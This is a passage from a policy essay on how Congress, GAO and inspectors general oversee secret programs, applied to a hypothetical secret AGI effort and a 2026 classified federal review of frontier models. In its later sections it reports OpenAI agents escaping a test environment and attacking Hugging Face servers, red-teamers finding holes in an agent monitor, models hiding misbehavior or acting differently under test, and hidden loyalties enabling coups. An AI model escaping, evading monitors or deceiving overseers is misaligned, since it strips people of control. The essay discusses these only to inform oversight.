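Aftergood was studying reactor safety when he began reading documents about the project. He came to believe that officials were hiding it mainly to avoid a public argument over nuclear rockets. He took his concerns to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose December 1992 audit concluded that the department had not adequately justified the project's special access status. FCW's *A career as a secrecy watchdog* (2006) reports that the excessive secrecy had limited debate about missile defense technology. Aftergood's view of the officials' motive is harder to confirm than a finding that the secrecy was unnecessary,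 because it requires proving why they wanted it.

By then the missile defense office had already spent $131 million on the project, according to GAO, or $139 million, according to the Pentagon auditors. The office had ended the project in fiscal year 1991, and the Air Force had taken over the work under an unclassified program, which it closed in January 1994. So the audit came too late to affect the secret phase, but FCW credits Aftergood's investigation with leading the Pentagon to supervise special access programs more closely.

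The department continued the practice. Soon afterward, Aftergood's group found traces of another secret Air Force nuclear rocket program, Lofty Thunder, and described it in the Federation of American Scientists' *POW/MIA Secrecy*. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny that the program existed.

#### The A-12

The Navy's A-12, a planned carrier-based stealth attack aircraft, was also a special access program. In 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it under a fixed-price contract worth up to about $4.8 billion. The companies were supposed to absorb any costs above that.

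Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, reviewed the department's main aircraft programs in early 1990 and told Congress in April that the A-12 should go ahead. On June 1 the contractors told the Navy that they would finish late, exceed the price ceiling and be unable to cover the difference.

The Navy asked one of its senior lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to find out why Cheney had not known. Beach reported in November that the companies' cost reports had indicated a serious overrun for months. People who worked on the program had seen the figures, but its managers relied on optimistic forecasts and did not pass the full warning upward. Beach put much of the blame on a culture in which officials did not want to deliver bad news, and expected more such failures. Special access rules probably made the problem worse by limiting who could check the forecasts, although ordinary weapons programs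 have also hidden overruns.

Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, after the government had paid about $2.7 billion. The Navy disciplined the officers responsible, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief had already resigned. The government demanded about $1.35 billion back from the companies, who replied that officials had withheld what they had learned about stealth technology in earlier secret programs. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that courts could not settle that argument without exposing military secrets, so it left each side with the money it had. The dispute ended in 2014, when the companies agreed to give the Navy $400 million in goods and services.

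Cheney had every clearance he needed, but people in his own department misled him. If managers of a secret AGI program gave similarly hopeful accounts of its safety tests, a cleared legislator could easily repeat them to Congress in good faith. An auditor would have to compare the managers' accounts with the raw results, as Beach did with the cost reports.

#### The National Reconnaissance Office's money

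The National Reconnaissance Office buys and runs the country's spy satellites. In August 1994, less than two years after the government acknowledged that the office existed, leaders of the Senate intelligence committee complained publicly about its new headquarters near Dulles Airport in Virginia. The complex had about a million square feet and would cost more than $300 million. The senators said nobody had clearly told them the full price. Intelligence officials replied that they had given Congress the information.

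The CIA and the Pentagon reviewed the project together and found no intent to mislead Congress, but they also found that the office had not followed budget rules under which the headquarters would have appeared as a separate new item. It had instead put the cost in its continuing, or "base", budget, where an expense could easily escape notice. Aftergood's testimony quotes Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate committee and wrote in 1992 that most base programs "go unscrutinized".

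The committee then looked harder at the office's accounts. In September 1995 newspapers reported that the office had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money from Congress. By May 1996 the estimate was close to $4 billion. The money had built up partly because Congress provided funds for satellites before the office needed them. Senior officials outside the office do not seem to have known how much there was.

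In February 1996 the CIA director and the secretary of defense removed the office's director and deputy director. These were substantial results for a committee with a small staff, although the money had been accumulating for years while Congress kept approving secret budgets. The same kind of audit could reveal to Congress a data center that an AGI program had hidden in an old budget line.

### A permanent auditor at the NSA

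GAO auditors worked inside the NSA from 1955, and in 1994 the CIA noted that a resident team was still in "nearly continuous contact" with the agency. The NSA gave the team documents, including detailed budget books, as long as its members had the right clearances and could store the papers securely. Walker told senators in 2008 that GAO still had space at the NSA but did not use it because Congress was not requesting any work.

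After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggested sending GAO auditors back to the NSA. He pointed out that the NSA's compliance director answers to the agency's head, while GAO would answer to Congress and could consider alternatives to a surveillance program. The intelligence community's inspector general had recently turned down a senator's request to review NSA surveillance, partly for lack of resources.

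Staffing figures also support his proposal. In 2008 Aftergood estimated that the intelligence committees had roughly 50 staff members overseeing a budget of about $50 billion. McClanahan said in 2022 that the GAO had more employees with top-level intelligence clearances than the two committees had staff.

The agencies' main objection is security. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence, Michael McConnell, wrote that, to protect sources and methods, agencies had traditionally declined to take part in GAO reviews of intelligence activities. Aftergood answered that there was no record of GAO's oversight ever compromising classified information. In the early 1980s the Senate intelligence committee had investigated a claim that Soviet spies had infiltrated GAO and found nothing to support it. A leak could still have gone unnoticed, but few agencies could show a better security record.

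Officials could also object that GAO serves many committees, so its reports might spread secrets well beyond the two committees that normally receive them. To address this concern, a 2007 Senate bill would have allowed only the intelligence committees or party leaders in Congress to request audits of sources, methods or covert action. GAO would have worked in the audited agency's offices and sent its findings only to the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the agency and whoever had requested the audit. Walker supported the bill, but Congress did not pass it.

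These safeguards answer most of the security objection, but it is less clear how much a resident team would find. Auditors had been at the NSA for two decades when the press and congressional investigators revealed in 1975 that the agency had been collecting copies of Americans' international telegrams. GAO's early work there was mainly financial, so its apparent failure to find the collection may reflect the questions it was asked more than its ability. A team at an AGI laboratory would need specialists who could examine model tests as well as invoices, and a committee willing to ask for that work.

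### GAO's position now

Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a longtime GAO official, became acting comptroller general. House appropriators had proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half for fiscal year 2026. Congress kept it at about $812 million, but the proposal showed that GAO, though independent of the president, is still vulnerable to budget cuts by Congress.

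GAO has done useful work on military AI, mostly about management. In 2023 it reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and could not fully identify its AI workforce. Such reviews can catch programs that waste money or lack qualified staff. Judging whether a frontier model is safe is a different task, and the 2026 order on federal review of those models gives GAO no role in it.

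## The classified federal review of frontier AI models since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a federal review of the most capable AI models before their developers release them. The order gives GAO no role and does not mention inspectors general or Congress. The review gives an early indication of which overseers would hear about a secret AGI effort, and how soon, though it is not such an effort itself.

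### What the order says

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for AI developers.

The benchmarking process tests the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting White House and other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

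Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access partly so they can protect critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer, though news reports tend to describe the period as coming before release in general. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

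The order says that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. On paper, a developer could decline to take part and release its model anyway. The order does not explain what happens if a developer takes part and officials dislike what they find.

The review also covers only part of what might worry people about AGI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order concentrates on cybersecurity, continuing a move away from the previous administration's concern with AI safety. A model could pass every test of its hacking ability and still behave dangerously in other ways.

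Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable, controllable and lawful. The memorandum also directs several officials, including the NSA's director, to help companies secure their data centers. The NSA is therefore likely to be a customer for some of the models it examines and a partner of the companies that build them.

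### The government intervened before it had written the rules

On June 12, while officials were still working on the framework, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut down both models worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, alleges that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the department used an export-control power the government had never before used to restrict access to an AI model.

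The department did not at first disclose its security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. After negotiating in private, the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all restrictions four days later. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

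These events make it harder to believe that cooperation is "voluntary." A company that had just watched a competitor lose its main products in an afternoon would think carefully before declining an invitation to cooperate. Five Democratic senators seem to have had this in mind in August, when they asked in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) what legal authority the administration used to tell a developer to change a model and raise the possibility of export controls if the developer refused.

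### What the companies saw

Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent back edits in late July. The final document appears to be dated July 31, a day before the deadline.

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it. Policymakers had expected details because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official told reporters that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

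White House staff went over the framework with industry, including Nvidia, the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites sources who said that only participating companies would get the details. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) found that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. A small developer might therefore learn the rules only after building a model that fell under them.

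The companies know their own systems, so their edits may well have improved the document. But they also have an interest in light obligations and in rules that suit large firms. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

### The testing center stops publishing

The public meanwhile lost a source of information. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been testing frontier models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the center published some of its research, including work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

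Within days of the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo, relaying the report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and said the center would probably keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order assigned the center's existing work to a new group.

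Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected before the end of the month. In a letter, he supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the published evaluations had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and given outside researchers something to build on.

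By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. This arrangement could affect oversight of the center as well as its independence. The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine the center, but the White House has no inspector general, so decisions made there would be harder to trace.

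### The lawsuit over seven pages

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also asked for the terms companies had accepted, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. In its complaint, the group says it wants the rules for using the benchmarks and the threshold, but no classified information, including the benchmarks and threshold themselves.

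The White House science office made the first release within two weeks, handing over 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September about producing records, but on October 30 the government refused to release the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest description of the refusal, summarizing the government's letter and its index of withheld documents. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said it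 could not release any part of them.

One record is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials seem to have been approving partners before they had finished the rules.

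The remaining record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited in response to the request for its legal authority but withheld as privileged. A draft that Trump had not yet signed is an unlikely source of legal authority, although according to the index it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

#### Is the framework classified?

The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some of it later, or the remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny quotes the letter as warning of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that does not quite match the standard for any of the three classification levels.

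| Item | Why the public cannot see it | Outsiders with access |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | The order makes the process classified | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for covered models | Classified, according to Axios | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Framework | The order does not classify it, but the government now cites national security, a cybersecurity law and privilege | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft, and other companies attended the August 4 meeting |
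| Trusted partners | The government cites national security, the same cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality | Labs that received the messages |
| Legal authority | The government cites privilege | None known |

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6. A judge may read the seven withheld pages privately to decide whether an exemption applies.

### Has any cleared overseer read it?

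It is unclear whether any congressional committee, the Gang of Eight, an inspector general or GAO has received or reviewed the framework. Protect Democracy alleges that "neither the public nor Congress has seen the rules", but an advocacy group would not necessarily know about a classified briefing. In August the White House would not say who had seen the framework.

The best clues come from legislators' requests. In the August letter, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Mark Warner sent nine questions to six officials and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked which agencies made the decisions, what standards and legal powers those agencies used, and how a company could appeal. Warner is also one of the Gang of Eight.

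On September 14 another of the eight, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that he wanted officials to explain how they tested frontier models before deployment and what safeguards they had. His statement gave no date for the briefing, and it is unclear whether it ever took place. Ten days later Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, was also pressing the White House for more AI oversight, according to Gold's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026).

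Warner and Schumer might have been expected to learn about a secret review early, so their requests suggest that nobody had told them enough. They may still have known something about it, since a senator who has heard about a program in secret can ask about it in public, as Wyden did with James Clapper in 2013. Schumer may also have wanted his colleagues to hear what he already knew.

#### No channel clearly fits

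It is unclear which committee had a right to see the framework. The NSA must keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it could describe testing an American company's product as cybersecurity work. The review is not a covert action, so the president does not have to give the Gang of Eight a finding. The 2022 rule on secret programs set up at the president's direction might apply to the benchmarking process and would require notice to the top two leaders of each chamber. However, a lawyer could argue that a set of classified tests is not such a program.

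Each inspector general would see only part of the review, because the order divides the work among three departments. The White House office that answered Protect Democracy's request has no inspector general. GAO could use its ordinary powers to seek records from the Treasury or the Commerce Department, but the NSA might call its tests intelligence work and refuse.

The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could still request the same seven pages. The administration might then claim executive privilege, but it would have to make that argument separately.

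#### A vote on a program with unpublished terms

Congress did have one chance to bargain. On July 14 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse created under the order to help companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. The White House did not name the participating companies or publish their terms. GOLD EAGLE seems to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

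In August the Senate passed a spending bill that would extend the protection into December, while the House passed one that would not. Legislators could have demanded the terms of GOLD EAGLE, and perhaps the framework too, as a condition of an extension. Otherwise they would renew a law without knowing how the government used it, much as many House members did when they extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2011.

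### The encryption findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. It became clear that month that officials had been discussing these weaknesses, a more urgent matter than a review framework.

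The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described what had happened in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics involved. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

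Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. The NSA then issued a public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, along with guidance on moving to the newer standards. All three companies welcomed the guidance.

This is probably the strongest case so far for confidential contact between AI companies and the government. If the companies had announced their progress in July, foreign codebreakers would have known where to look, and the organizations that needed to replace their encryption would have had no instructions. The secrecy lasted for months and ended with a warning that people could act on. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking", which seems fair with regard to the timing.

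The request to pause research differs from the decision to delay an announcement. Executive Order 14409 does not mention asking a company to stop a line of work. Whether a private laboratory should pursue codebreaking mathematics, and who may tell it to stop, are policy questions that would normally interest Congress. Asking companies to change what they research also makes the arrangement look more like government direction and less like a review of finished products. The Axios account does not mention any briefing of Congress.

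#### "Like a secret regulatory regime"

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the system was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". Protect Democracy had used almost the same words in its complaint in September. The two sources have very different sympathies, which makes the description more believable.

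The report does not name the models, give the dates of the rejections or identify the people who described the process. The "several" rejected models may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models whose problems in June were already public. But if officials have also been rejecting others, they have done so under an order that disclaims any licensing power, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies agreed freely.

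The NSA is at least a sensible choice for the technical work. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle an encryption emergency. He thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly helps explain why Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the president's new AI task force. An essay in Tech Policy Press warns that the order puts the most important judgments about powerful AI inside an agency whose culture is built on secrecy, and that companies and others will find it hard to contest decisions they cannot examine.

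### Reasons for secrecy, and the replies

The government has never published a full defense of its position, so the only sources for its reasons are the October letter, a few remarks to reporters and the order.

The government has clear reasons to protect the benchmark. If it published a detailed test of hacking ability, an adversary would learn what American officials can detect, and a developer who knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. The government also says that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Publishing those names could help competitors, and hackers might learn which organizations have unreleased models on their computers. Officials must also consider how to warn people about a serious weakness without causing panic.

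These reasons are less convincing for the framework as a whole. Under the order, the framework should set out how the government must protect a company's model and secrets, how long officials may keep access, and how they choose trusted partners. A few technical details might need to stay secret, but it is harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing that a federal employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The government says it cannot separate any releasable part, and so far nobody outside the government has been able to check that claim. VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's role, also found it "not entirely clear" why the administration hides the heavier regulation.

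In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that unaccountable rules would lose the public's trust and that open discussion would help the United States stay ahead of China.

#### Critics on the right

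Critics on the right mostly worry about government discretion over business. In August a writer for the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) attacked the "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" because outsiders would not know its criteria, the companies it covered or the reasoning behind any result. The piece links to another Cato article whose title suggests that the White House's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". The comparison has some force, because a drug company that fails a review at least knows the published rules and can appeal under them.

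#### Critics on the left and in the center

Protect Democracy is more concerned about favoritism. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has used regulation to play companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that restricted how others could use their technology. Allen contends that officials with that record should not decide in secret who may release a model. This is a reason to publish the criteria even if every decision so far has been honest, because outsiders could not distinguish honest decisions from favoritism.

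The five Democratic senators argued, as a Republican might have, that customers who cannot predict whether Washington will suddenly block an American model may switch to a Chinese one. They wrote that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence because many other things can move a share price, but the worry about predictability is reasonable.

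Protect Democracy also compares the government's silence with what companies disclosed after a serious accident. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. The two groups studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Other developers could use these reports to improve their own tests, but they could not find out whether the federal review tested for the same behavior.

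The dispute is about the rules, since the lawsuit does not seek the tests. Manes's distinction between a sealed search warrant and a secret law of searches fits it closely. A defender of the government could argue that an accident report describes a failure that has already happened, while a test protocol shows what officials will look for next, but that argument supports secrecy only for the tests.

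### Bills and the new Congress

When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the order in July, it suggested that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. It mentioned two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, introduced in the House before the order, would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models.

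Either could make some AI testing more visible, but the Service's short descriptions do not mention reports to Congress about the classified review, or audits of it by GAO or an inspector general. The five senators also asked for a law and a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework", but did not propose any text.

A narrower bill could require officials to tell named committees about every model they had delayed or rejected, the legal power they had used and any request to pause research. It could also give GAO access to the records wherever they were held, so that agencies could not send auditors back and forth. Congress has already tied spending on some secret intelligence programs to prior notice, and could do the same here. The Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the order's clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, so appropriators have an opportunity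 to ask questions.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party, so the change does not improve anyone's right to a restricted briefing. It matters more for the committees, where Democrats who could only write letters in 2026 will choose chairs, call hearings and issue subpoenas. A majority on the Senate intelligence committee could also start the Section 8 process for publishing classified information.

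Senators may find it easiest to get the framework from the companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and the Senate can enforce a subpoena against a company more easily than against the executive branch. The administration could try to stop the companies from complying, especially if it now considers the document classified. But senators could identify the document by its title, date and length, because Protect Democracy's lawsuit forced the government to list it.

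Passing a law would be harder because Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Budd and Young have shown that some Republicans want more information about AI testing, but neither has had to vote against the president to get it. The new majority could more easily attach a reporting requirement to a spending bill that the administration needs.

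## Whether cleared overseers could judge a secret AGI effort

Someone overseeing a secret AGI effort would have to learn about the AI system itself. A senator who obtained the federal framework for reviewing frontier models would learn which rules officials follow, but little about how any particular system behaves. Congress and the inspectors general have legal ways to get much of the information about such a system, but they employ few people who could interpret it.

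### What an overseer would need to know

Most overseers would probably start with the results of capability tests, which indicate what the system could do if someone misused it or lost control of it. The intelligence committees could demand the results from an intelligence agency, the defense committees from the Pentagon, and an inspector general could take them from the files. Interpreting them is harder, because a low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. The NSA probably has the people in government best qualified to interpret the results, but if the NSA ran the program, they would be judging their own agency's work.

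An overseer would also need a record of safety incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment or deceiving its supervisors. Employees could report these to an inspector general, who could then read the logs. But the logs would contain only what the monitoring software caught. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in its *Updates* a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR also warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehavior. An inspector general would therefore need someone who could test the monitoring as well as read its output.

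Finding out who may give the system orders is closer to ordinary auditing. A well-run program would have written rules, a list of accounts, and a record of everyone who had retrained the system or changed its standing instructions. Inspectors general have long checked records against rules, and a lawyer and a computer security specialist could do most of the work. But the people with the most access might be able to alter the records.

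Staff on a secret project might use its AI system to write code, design its successor or advise officials on what to tell Congress long before anyone outside the project had access to it. GAO could trace computing time and spending at the Pentagon, and the committees could ask for usage figures. They would still need an AI researcher to explain the figures, because the hours a model spends on a task do not measure how much it contributed.

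Cleared overseers would find it hardest to tell whether the system had a hidden loyalty, meaning that someone had trained it to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. An inspector general could collect the training records and question the engineers, and an engineer who knew of the loyalty might come forward. Otherwise, someone would have to look for it in the training data and the model itself. Few people can do that, and many of them work for AI companies.

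A secret program would make qualified outsiders even scarcer. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball have argued that careful regulation is impossible when even many experts do not know what companies are building.

### The double black box

Classification hides what the government is doing. An AI system's internal processes are also hard to examine, so even the officials who use it may not know why it made a particular recommendation. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and in a 2025 book with the same main title.

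A security clearance gives an overseer access to secret records but does not ensure that the overseer can understand them. After a CIA interrogation, a determined investigator could read the cables and work out who had decided what. If an official followed an AI system's advice, the investigator might find a complete record of the advice and still be unable to explain why the system gave it, and the official might honestly not know either.

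Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute. If Congress can't agree on one, she thinks it should at least require reports on how agencies use AI. She also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff, and a process in which several agencies review high-risk tools before anyone uses them. Allies, states and technology companies could also act as checks, since the government needs their help and they often know things it does not.

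In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a mostly favorable review, Patel (2025) questioned whether the covert action and war powers laws would be suitable models for overseeing military AI. These laws assume separate events that officials can report, whereas a military AI system may run in the background all day. Congress would have to decide which of the system's decisions officials must report. Patel also asked whether legislators should see training data, case studies or simulations, and whether they and their staff could evaluate them.

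The objection about events is probably weaker for a program that builds AGI than for an agency that uses AI in its operations. Training runs begin and end, and managers decide when staff may start using a new model, so Congress could require notice of these events. The objection about expertise is just as strong for an AGI program, and it is the best argument for Deeks's joint committee. The old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the staff and the information, but it also shared the ambitions of the people it oversaw. According to Patel, Deeks herself points out that Congress may not want to look closely while both parties see AI as the key to a new cold war with China.

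Patel is especially doubtful about relying on technology companies, which may misstate how reliable their systems are or refuse to share data. Anthropic tested that doubt in 2026 by letting outsiders study how fast its models were improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models themselves.

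Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share.

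A legislator who heard in a briefing that progress had "doubled" would miss most of this uncertainty and perhaps some of the meaning. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so the extra progress had to come from better methods. Cotra estimated that methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so doubling the speed takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten times the labor, because researchers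 use up the easier discoveries sooner.

That figure is very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, but they voted with emoji reactions and METR gave the result little weight. Even so, few congressional aides could have worked out from "twice as fast" that AI might be speeding up researchers' work tenfold.

#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

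In November, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It had worked on narrower terms for a review it published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Cleared overseers usually have less freedom than METR had in November. Wyden could warn that the government had secretly reinterpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not publish a table of the kinds of evidence he had seen.

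METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had no way to insist on it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies. A member of the Gang of Eight who breaks the rules of a briefing similarly risks losing access. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

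A congressional committee, by contrast, can compel a company to produce documents but may not understand them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recommended that Congress subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) A committee that did this would probably need to hire people like METR's reviewers to interpret the documents.

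#### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a risk report published in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

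The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is plausibly the cause. An ordinary reader of the public wording would have thought the company was further from the threshold than it was, although the wording was not false and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low.

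METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

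In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk. The managers of a secret AGI program would write summaries like these for Congress, and they would have the same reasons to choose the more reassuring wording. A committee could catch them doing this only if someone on its side read the underlying figures.

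#### A request from the House of Commons

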